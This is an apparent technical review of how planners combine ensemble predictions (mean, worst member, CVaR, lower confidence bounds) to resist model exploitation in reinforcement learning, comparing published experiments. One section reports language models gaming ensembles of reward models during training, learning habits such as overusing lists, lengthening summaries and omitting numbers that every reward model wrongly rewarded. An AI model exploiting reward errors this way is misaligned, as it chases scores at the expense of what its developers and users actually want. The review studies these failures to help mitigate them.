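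It likewise discards low predictions from a minority of members when applied across the ensemble. In the earlier comparison of four plans, plan C had predictions of 15, 15, 15, 15 and 0. Its median and trimmed mean are both 15, the highest of the four plans, so both rules select the plan that the worst-member rule and CVaR rank last. Subtracting a penalty based on the typical distance from the median does not help, because that distance is 0 for plan C.

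A planner can use a robust average, such as the median-of-means, to combine each member's rollouts, and then apply CVaR or the LCB to the K results for pessimism. The median-of-means divides a sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. This limits the influence of extreme values while still estimating the mean. The groups must be large enough for a rare disaster to appear in most of them, or the median will discard it.

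### How heavy are the tails of real world models?

Direct measurements of how heavy the tails are remain scarce. Lu and colleagues found that errors come in spikes, but this does not show how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports an extreme case. Du and Chen tested a world model on 479,968 recorded transitions of a simulated robot arm and calculated its log loss, which is large when the model gave the true outcome a very low probability. The highest loss was 141 million per dimension. For a normal distribution, this corresponds to an outcome about 17,000 predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean.

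A figure like that shows extreme overconfidence, but not necessarily a large error in the state, because even a small error gives an enormous loss if the predicted standard deviation is close to zero. Capping a coefficient in the model, which keeps the predicted noise from vanishing, reduced the maximum to 193. A single maximum, however large, also does not prove that the variance is infinite.

The closest thing to a proper tail measurement is for reward models, networks that predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for inputs with extreme scores and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point. The paper also proved that if the reward error is heavy-tailed, some policies can still reach arbitrarily high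 reward under this penalty with no real improvement over the starting model.

An engineer can roughly estimate the tail exponent of a world model's errors from a large set of simulated plans with known true returns, by counting the errors above some high threshold and those above twice that threshold. If the second count is an eighth of the first, the exponent is near 3. The test plans should come from the planner's own search, because errors on ordinary data may have a lighter tail.

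### Errors that every member shares

Suppose all five members predict a return of 10 for a route through a doorway in each of two buildings. In the first building, the doorway is open and the return is 10. In the second, it has a glass door, which never appeared in the recorded data, and the return is −90. Because the predictions are identical, every rule for combining them gives the route the same score in both buildings.

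Afrin and Shihab prove the general version. Adding any quantity to each candidate's true value and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the members' scores unchanged, so no rule can detect the difference without outside information or further assumptions.

Their formulas also show how misleading disagreement can be. Let each member's error be a shared part with variance C plus an independent part of its own with variance U. With K members:

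- The variance of the average prediction's error is C + U/K.
- The expected variance between the members' predictions is U × (K − 1)/K.

| Shared variance C | Own variance U | Members | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 25 | 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The members of the ensemble in the first row disagree twice as much as those in the second row, but the ensemble's error is less than half as large. Increasing the number of members from five to 100 barely reduces the error, as with any ensemble whose members are correlated.

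#### Shared errors in world models

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism that can hide errors from an ensemble. In *Biased Dreams*, they studied the type of world model used in Dreamer agents. This model compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. They trained five extra networks to predict the next internal state and used disagreement between the networks as a warning of errors.

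Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back to familiar ones, even when the real robot would not have. The five networks then agreed again, although the simulated robot was still far from where the real one would have been. If the familiar states had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. By contrast, a conventional ensemble that predicted the robot's joint positions and speeds produced unstable predictions with high disagreement. Berger and colleagues regard their account of the drift as an observation rather than a definitive result.

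Other measurements are mixed. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when they were random. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robotic world model and found a correlation of at least 0.58 between disagreement and error at a fixed rollout depth in all five checks. Disagreement also tracked error within individual rollouts. Disagreement can therefore be informative, but the random-action result suggests that it can fail when a search leaves the kind of behaviour the models were trained on.

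### What happened with reward models

Language-model developers have compared these rules directly, using ensembles of reward models. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This is random shooting with answers in place of plans, and it fails in the same way.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the "true" judge and trained five small ones to imitate it. They compared the mean, the worst member and the variance penalty as rules for choosing among up to 12,500 answers per prompt. When the training labels were clean, all three worked well. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, searching more answers eventually lowered the true score under the mean, but not under the other two rules.

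They also trained the language model itself against each score. Here the two pessimistic rules alone reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model removed it. With a single reward model, removing the problem required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion with labels from human raters. They trained language models from scratch with five random seeds and built one reward model on each, to make the members as different as possible. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the original language model. The search chose each answer from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers.

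| Rule | Summaries, small models | Summaries, medium models | Summaries, large models | Assistant answers, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| LCB (λ = 1) | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Median | 71.5 | 84.6 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Worst member | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 | 77.9 |

Using an ensemble mattered more than the choice of rule for combining its predictions. Pessimism helped slightly with the smallest models, and the mean was best with the others. These results probably differ from those of Coste and colleagues for two reasons. Their wrong labels made the members disagree much more, and their search was about 200 times as large, which made rare overestimates more likely to be selected.

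No rule for combining scores prevented the errors that all members shared. After training against the ensemble's mean score, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8 per cent in the human-rated data. Summaries doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Every member rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the language model far from the rated examples, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

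These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and later work has mostly added theory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) favors the minimum over the mean or an LCB. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to a training method without a separate reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how fast averaging reduces the problem.

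*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) shows that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of one formula, the exponential utility from the comparison of the rules. The full formula handles extreme values much better than the variance penalty, which approximates it. With θ = 0.2, if one member in five wrongly predicts a loss of 100, the full formula lowers the score by 92, whereas the variance penalty lowers it by 180. If one member wrongly predicts a gain, the full formula raises the score by at most about 1.1, however large the predicted gain.

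Afrin and Shihab recently ran a small test. A language model that was right only 3 per cent of the time wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges chose among them. The minimum and an uncertainty penalty each picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single judge for 9. The differences from the mean could easily be due to chance.

They also tried to certify a limit on how far search could exploit the judges, using known correct answers as the outside information their proof requires. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

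## Which rule has done best in experiments?

A fair comparison of scoring rules uses the same ensemble, search and data, and changes only how the predictions are combined into one score. Most published planners differ in several of these, so a planner's good benchmark result is weak evidence for its scoring rule. A driving experiment from 2020 came closer to a fair comparison than most, and scoring plans by the ensemble's average gave almost the same results as scoring them by its worst member.

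### Robust Imitative Planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble on trips driven by the autopilot built into the CARLA driving simulator. Given a scene and a candidate path, each member estimates how likely the autopilot would be to drive that path. This score measures resemblance to expert driving, not predicted return. The planner adds a term to the score for ending near the goal and searches for the best path by gradient ascent.

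Robust Imitative Planning scores a path by either its worst or its average score across the ensemble members. The experiments also tested the planner with the best member's score and with a single model. They used four kinds of scene absent from training. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an infraction, with the published margins, and totals calculated from the published figures.

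| Scene | Runs | Worst member | Average | Best member | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 70 | 87 ± 14 | 84 ± 14 | 69 ± 9 | 74 ± 11 |
| Busy town | 110 | 63 ± 5 | 65 ± 23 | 51 ± 21 | 47 ± 15 |
| Hills | 40 | 88 ± 13 | 98 ± 8 | 75 ± 0 | 70 ± 11 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 42 ± 6 | 38 ± 6 | 6 ± 10 | 20 ± 9 |
| All runs | 270 | 69 | 70 | 51 | 53 |

Filos and colleagues call the margins standard errors, but they look like standard deviations across the ten trials of each route. On hills, for example, the averaging rule failed once in 40 runs, so nine trials scored 100 per cent and one scored 75. That gives a mean of 97.5 and a standard deviation of 7.9, which are exactly the published figures. The standard errors would be about a third as large.

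The results don't clearly favor either rule. The worst-member rule succeeded in 186 runs and the average in 188. The largest gap in any kind of scene was four runs out of 40, on hills. If the runs were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The worst-member rule had fewer infractions per kilometre in three of the four kinds of scene, but the margins of error were wide.

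The worst-member rule did slightly better than the averaging rule in a second test, which involved predicting the path a vehicle took in recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore. Its mean error was 3 per cent lower in Boston and 1.4 per cent lower in Singapore. Both gaps exceed the published margins of error, but the test did not involve driving a car with these predictions.

The best-member rule, which uses the highest score any ensemble member gives a path, clearly did worst, succeeding on only 3 of 50 roundabout runs. It makes the planner follow whichever member overrates a path most.

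The near tie between the other two rules may arise because the scores are logarithms of likelihoods. Suppose three members give a path likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001. Their ordinary average is 0.6, but the average of their logarithms is −4.7, which corresponds to a likelihood of 0.009. A path that all three members rate at 0.1 scores higher. One very low score is enough to rule out a path even under the average, so averaging is already a cautious rule in this experiment. Averaging predicted returns is less sensitive to a single low score, so the result may not carry over to it.

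The search method also affected the results. Filos and colleagues replaced gradient ascent with a fixed library of 64 typical paths, which made planning 20 times faster. The library worked equally well in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. They also suggest CVaR for cases where one ensemble member is uselessly pessimistic, but report no test of it.

Filos and colleagues also studied 50 scenes that had ended in a crash. They found that disagreement among the ensemble members, measured as the variance of their scores four seconds before the accident, gave a useful warning, while a single model's likelihood did not. Disagreement about states was a much poorer guide to collisions in Wang's robot arena, where the hazards were ordinary obstacles rather than unfamiliar roads.

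### Planners that use CVaR

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL (Cautious Adaptation in RL), a modification of PETS, the averaging planner. CARL is designed for a robot that trains in many harmless simulated environments and then must act in a new one where failure can do harm. In one task, the robot learns to balance poles of length 0.4 to 0.8 and then faces one as long as 2.5. The robot never observes which environment it is in, so the spread of the ensemble's predictions has to cover that uncertainty too.

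For each plan, CARL simulates N particles and scores only the worst half of them:

score = (sum of the returns in the lowest half) / N

If four particles return 16, 12, 10 and 2, the score is (10 + 2)/4 = 3, while CVaR at α = 0.5 is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Dividing by N instead of the number of particles in the tail halves every plan's score, so apart from ties the ranking is the same as under CVaR. Zhang and colleagues chose the worst half by rule of thumb. They pool all the particles, so the score depends on random noise as well as disagreement.

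CARL also has a version for dangers that the reward does not reflect, such as a car driving with its wheels on the kerb to save time. This version keeps the average return and subtracts λ times the predicted probability of a catastrophe, summed over the steps of the plan. It needs training data with labelled catastrophic states. The probability is averaged over the ensemble members, so the caution comes from the added penalty, not from combining the predictions pessimistically.

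The tasks were to balance a longer pole, drive a wider car, run with a disabled leg joint and manipulate larger balls with a robotic hand. Zhang and colleagues report that CARL achieved higher rewards and had fewer catastrophic failures than meta-learning and other baselines in all four. Meta-learning methods, which train an agent to adapt quickly, differ from CARL in much more than the scoring rule, so this comparison does not show that CVaR itself caused the improvement. CARL also becomes less cautious as it gathers data in the new environment, because the particles' predicted returns become more similar.

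#### RAMCO's CVaR is an LCB

Yu and Rosendo (2021), in *Risk-Aware Model-Based Control*, describe RAMCO, a planner that uses CVaR with α = 0.05. They don't average the lowest 5 per cent of the sampled returns. They fit a normal distribution to all the returns and use the formula for a normal tail, which in terms of returns is

CVaR = m − [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] × s

where φ is the height of the normal curve. At α = 0.05 the bracket is 2.06, so the rule is really an LCB with λ = 2.06.

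An LCB this strict can lower a plan's score when one of its predictions rises, as described in the comparison of the rules. Plan D in that comparison had predictions of 30, 12, 12, 12 and 12. Its true CVaR is at least 12 for any α, but the normal formula at α = 0.05 gives it 0.7, far below plan A's certain 10.

The paper also gives the objective in a second form, in which the bracket multiplies all of s − m. Under this form, the best plan is the one with the highest m − s, which is an LCB with λ = 1, and α does not affect the choice. It is unclear from the paper which form the software used.

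RAMCO's world model is a single network that makes varied predictions by randomly switching off some of its units. At every step, the planner fits a normal distribution to a batch of these predictions and draws the next state from it. This resembles redrawing the ensemble member at every step, which understates the spread of returns because persistent errors partly cancel over a rollout.

The main test used a simulated four-legged robot. Each method had 80,000 steps, and RAMCO spent the first 20,000 collecting data with a random policy, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) or PPO. The results are averages of three runs:

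- With random initial data, RAMCO earned about the same average return as PETS.
- With data from SAC or PPO, its returns varied less than those of PETS.
- With data from PPO, its average return was lower than that of PETS.

All three versions used the same α, so the differences between them must come from the initial data. RAMCO and PETS also differ in their world model, search method and frequency of retraining. The study therefore doesn't show that CVaR made the returns steadier.

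Yu and Rosendo also tested RAMCO on artificial environments made from random neural networks. The PPO version beat every rival when the state had 10 dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, its returns peaked during data collection and fell once the planner took over. The world model was too poor at that size for any scoring rule to compensate.

#### CVaR without a world model

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applies CVaR to an ensemble of value networks, each of which predicts a distribution of returns. It pools these distributions before computing the CVaR, and proves that the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the members' separate CVaRs. If one member predicts a return of 10 with certainty and another predicts 0 with certainty, then at α = 0.5 the separate CVaRs average 5 and the pooled CVaR is 0. The gap comes entirely from disagreement, because neither member predicts any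 randomness.

RACER trained a tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road in the real world. The car reached speeds more than 10 per cent higher and failed less than half as often during training. RACER also limited the car to a narrow range of cautious actions at first and widened that range as the value networks became more certain, so CVaR accounts for only part of the improvement. The result still shows that caution need not reduce performance, since a car that crashes less often can spend more of its training driving.

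### Penalising noise or unfamiliarity

Vlastelica's group separated two sources of spread that pooled CVaR mixes. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, built RAZER, a planner based on a five-member ensemble. It penalises aleatoric uncertainty and, while collecting data, rewards epistemic uncertainty:

score = average return − a × (predicted noise, summed over the steps) + b × (disagreement, summed over the steps)

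Both sums use standard deviations of predicted states, and a and b are weights. To separate noise from disagreement, RAZER simulates noisy particles as PETS does, and it also simulates a rollout from average predictions without sampled noise. It measures noise from the variances that the members predict for the particles, and disagreement from the difference between the members' outputs along the noise-free rollout.

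One test used a maze with three bridges over lava. The shortest had strong random gusts of wind, another had no walls, and the longest had walls and was safe. PETS found one route and kept to it, so its model learned nothing about the rest of the maze. With the bonus for disagreement, the agent explored far more of the maze.

Vlastelica and colleagues then took a model trained on this wider data and changed only the noise penalty. Without the penalty, the agent reached the goal in 29 of 50 runs (58 per cent). With the best penalty weight, it reached the goal in 48 (96 per cent), far too large a difference to be due to chance. With very large weights, the agent became so cautious that it moved slowly and received less reward.

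Averaging failed here partly because the planner simulates only a few particles. Suppose a gust blows the agent off the bridge in 3 per cent of crossings. With 20 particles, the chance that none falls is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent, and the crossing then looks safe. A penalty on the predicted noise applies even when no particle falls. Averaging over more particles would give some of the same protection.

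A similar effect appeared on a half-cheetah whose actions became noisy above a certain speed. Without the penalty, the robot sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower than the cautious version. In a third task, a robot arm had to move a box through a region where its grip was unreliable. RAZER slid the box along the table and lifted it only after leaving that region. It dropped the box in fewer than 20 of 100 runs, even with considerable noise. That test used the true simulator instead of a learned model, so there was no epistemic uncertainty.

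These results support a penalty on randomness that the members agree about. They are not evidence for penalising disagreement.

#### A penalty on the variance of predicted states

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, did penalise unfamiliarity. Their planner keeps one ensemble member for each particle throughout a rollout. It works out the penalty in four steps:

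1. At each step of the plan, calculate the variance of each part of the predicted state across the particles.
2. Divide it by the typical variance for that part of the state at that step, taken from earlier rollouts.
3. Average the results over all steps and all parts of the state.
4. Subtract β times this average from the predicted return.

Unlike plain state penalties, Step 2 puts angles and distances on a common scale and keeps later steps from dominating just because errors build up. As a side effect, a typical plan gets a penalty of about β whatever its length. The return grows with the number of steps, so the same β has less effect in a long plan than in a short one.

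Radic Webster and Flach tested the penalty by having the planner balance a pole on a cart. They trained the ensemble on transitions from random actions, excluding those in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side, then fixed the models and let the planner act. With the penalty, the cart spent less time in the excluded region and earned less reward, and its results varied less between the three random seeds.

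The experiment confirms that the penalty keeps the agent in familiar states. It does not show that this made the cart safer, because "unsafe" meant only "missing from the data". With a fixed ensemble, the planner could not learn that some of the states it avoided were harmless, so avoiding them hurt its performance in every episode.

### EfficientTDMPC

*Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment on an LCB. Evers and colleagues started from BMPC, a planner in the TD-MPC family. These planners predict a few steps ahead in a compressed internal state and use a value network to estimate the return beyond those steps. Evers and colleagues replaced BMPC's single dynamics model with four, called heads, and kept its two value networks. Pairing each head with each value network gives 4 × 2 = 8 estimates of a plan's return.

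#### What averaging achieved

When the agent acts, it uses the plain mean of the eight estimates. Evers and colleagues tested the effect of adding dynamics heads to BMPC on five simulated tasks. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent improves sooner or performs better.

| Dynamics heads | Gain over one head |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 8 | 33% |

Averaging during the search accounts for only part of this gain. The reward and value networks also train on every head's rollouts, so they learn to compensate for the errors of several models instead of one.

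Evers and colleagues also tested the planning step on its own. From 512 recorded states in each of four tasks, they searched for the best sequence of three actions twice, once with a single head and value network and once with the mean of all eight estimates. They then carried out the actions in the true simulator. The single estimate predicted a large improvement over the agent's ordinary policy, but the planned actions often did worse than that policy. The mean predicted a smaller improvement and was more accurate. The simulator check relied on the learned value networks for the return after the third action, so it measures only part of the planner's error.

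This directly demonstrates model exploitation and how much plain averaging reduces it. The complete method, which also averages estimates from plans cut off at different lengths, matched BMPC's final performance in 57 per cent fewer steps. Training time rose only from 45 to 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions because the researchers reduced the computation in another part of the algorithm.

#### Where the LCB helped

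The agent uses the LCB for a different job. It regularly returns to old states in its memory, plans again from them with its current models, and trains its policy to imitate the new plans. This is called reanalysis. The agent never carries out these plans, so no real experience corrects a plan that exploits an error. Evers and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for disagreement when scoring them:

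score = mean − β × s/√8

where s is the standard deviation of the eight estimates. On eight tasks with eight seeds each, they compared β = 10 with β = 0. The penalty helped on tasks in which an episode can end early, for example because a humanoid robot falls over. It did not help on the others.

As a rule of thumb, Evers and colleagues apply the penalty to tasks that can end early, and they note that other groups have found the same pattern. Their own test supports the rule only weakly, because the tasks that can end early all came from one benchmark, HumanoidBench, and four of the five that cannot came from another, the DeepMind Control Suite. The fifth, crawling, was the only HumanoidBench task without early ending. If its result had matched those of the other HumanoidBench tasks, the results would have split by benchmark instead. The rule is plausible, though, because a fall that ends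 the episode forfeits all later reward, so an overestimate when the agent is close to falling can lose a lot of reward.

On four HumanoidBench tasks, also applying the penalty while the agent was acting brought no further benefit. This fits the paper's reasoning about reanalysis, because an agent that acts on an overrated plan can learn from the mistake.

#### How strict is β = 10?

The penalty is β times the standard error, s/√8, so it matches an ordinary LCB with λ = β/√8. By Samuelson's inequality, the lowest of eight estimates is at most √7 ≈ 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, so any λ above 2.65 is at least as strict as the worst-member rule. An LCB is guaranteed to be monotonic only when λ is at most 1/√7 ≈ 0.38.

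| β | Equivalent λ | Compared with the lowest of the eight estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | never below it |
| 3 | 1.06 | above or below it |
| 10 | 3.54 | never above it |
| 30 | 10.6 | never above it |

Suppose seven estimates are 12 and one is 4. Their mean is 11 and their standard deviation is 2.65. With β = 10, the score is 11 − 10 × 2.65/√8 = 1.6, well below the lowest estimate.

Evers and colleagues tried all these values on a humanoid walking task with six seeds. β = 10 did best, and β = 30 did worse but still better than no penalty. The most successful rule on this task was therefore one that can rank one plan below another even when all eight estimates favour the first. This theoretical fault evidently did not outweigh the benefit of steering the policy towards plans on which the estimates agree. Nobody tried the worst-member rule or CVaR instead, so a milder or monotonic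 rule might have done as well.

Evers and colleagues acknowledge that the standard error is too small, because the eight estimates share components and so are not independent. The true standard error would be s/√4, or 1.4 times as large, if all the disagreement came from the four dynamics heads, and s/√2, or twice as large, if it all came from the two value networks. In practice β compensates for the difference, but its size then doesn't indicate a level of confidence.

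The formula also makes the penalty depend on the size of the ensemble. With eight dynamics heads instead of four, there would be 16 estimates, and β = 10 would give λ = 2.5 instead of 3.54. This rule therefore gets more lenient as the ensemble grows, unlike the worst-member rule, which gets stricter.

### When the search is the problem

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) prove that random search can fail with high probability over long horizons, even with a perfect model and value function, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. They question the assumption that a better model makes a better planner.

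Suppose that at each step only a tenth of the possible actions are good, and a plan succeeds only if every action is good. If a planner tries 500 random plans, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99 per cent for two steps, 39 per cent for three and 0.05 per cent for six. A scoring rule can only choose among the plans tried, so it cannot help when none of them is good.

Chang and colleagues also added a planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts from a learned policy, and MR.Q performed worse. TD-MPC2, another agent, benefits from planning although its model is less accurate than MR.Q's. Whether planning helps therefore depends on more than model accuracy.

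Their third finding, which bears directly on pessimism, is that the value network's estimates became too high when they replaced the learned policy with a planner for collecting data and changed nothing else. This is a form of the optimizer's curse that persists after the search ends, because the agent keeps learning from the inflated values. Retraining on real experience, which protects PETS, evidently did not remove the bias here.

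Evers and colleagues report that the agent Chang's group developed in response needs pessimism to do well on HumanoidBench but can do worse with it on the DeepMind Control Suite. Both groups found this same pattern on the two benchmarks. A penalty also had mixed effects on Ni and colleagues' long-rollout agent, turning failure into success on some datasets but hurting performance on others.

To save time, Evers and colleagues cut the number of candidates in EfficientTDMPC's reanalysis from 512 to 64. This slightly improved the results on HumanoidBench and only slightly reduced them on the other benchmark. These results are consistent with the idea that search creates part of the problem, since a smaller search has fewer chances to find an overrated plan, but the researchers did not test whether that was the cause.

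### Putting the settings on one scale

Each planner's setting can be converted into a deduction from the mean, even though the settings look unrelated. The next table assumes normally distributed returns and many samples. Its last column uses an earlier example, in which the standard deviation is 10 across the members' average returns, 20 across single rollouts within a member, and therefore 22.4 across pooled rollouts.

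| Planner | Setting | Deduction in standard deviations | Which standard deviation | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | α = 0.5 | 0.80 | pooled rollouts | 18 |
| RAMCO, normal-tail formula | α = 0.05 | 2.06 | pooled rollouts | 46 |
| EfficientTDMPC | β = 10 | 3.54 | separate estimates of the average return | 35 |

EfficientTDMPC has the largest multiplier, but RAMCO would deduct more points here because its standard deviation includes the noise in each rollout. If the rollouts had no noise, EfficientTDMPC would deduct more. Two planners described as using CVaR can also differ by a factor of 2.6 in how much they deduct.

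Given differences like these, one pessimistic rule may beat another because of its shape or simply because it applies a better amount of caution. The following table lists what each study changed, including some studies from earlier parts of the subject.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filos and colleagues | Worst, average or best member | Ensemble, search, scenes | Worst and average about equal, best member much worse |
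| Zhang and colleagues | Whole method, against meta-learning and other baselines | Tasks | More reward and fewer failures for the cautious planner |
| Yu and Rosendo | Model, search, initial data and rule together | Tasks, number of steps | Average similar to PETS with random initial data |
| Stachowicz and Levine | Whole method, without a world model | Driving task | Faster driving, less than half the failures |
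| Vlastelica and colleagues | Weight on predicted noise | Model, search, maze | Success rose from 58% to as much as 96% |
| Radic Webster and Flach | Weight on variance of predicted states | Models, task | Less time in unfamiliar states, less reward |
| Evers and colleagues | Weight of the LCB in reanalysis | Rest of the agent | Helped on tasks that can end early, not on others |
| Chang and colleagues | Planner or learned policy for collecting data | Rest of the agent | Search made value estimates too high |
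| Guo and colleagues | Which of the sampled models to use, and how many to sample | Rest of the agent | Best setting differed by robot |
| Lu and colleagues | Type and weight of state penalty, horizon, ensemble size | Datasets, policy training | Ensemble spread chosen on 9 of 12 datasets |
| Wang | Risk term and its weight | Starting positions, obstacles | Obstacle distance far better than disagreement |
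| Ni and colleagues | Weight of a per-step penalty | Other settings | No single weight clearly helped on average |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Mean, LCB, median or worst member | Reward models, candidate answers | Small differences, with the mean usually best |

Eisenstein's comparison of the LCB with the worst-member rule is the clearest case of unequal strictness. With five members, the worst-member rule is usually stricter than an LCB with λ = 1, which may fully explain why it scored slightly lower in all four tests. An LCB with λ of about 1.4 would have made the comparison fairer.

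The comparison by Filos and colleagues has a related limit. It tests only the worst member and the average, so a rule between them in pessimism could have beaten both. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by tuning λ for each penalty, but their search also varied the horizon and the ensemble size. Vlastelica, Evers and Ni each varied the weight of a single penalty. Their results isolate the effect of more or less caution but can't rank that penalty against other rules.
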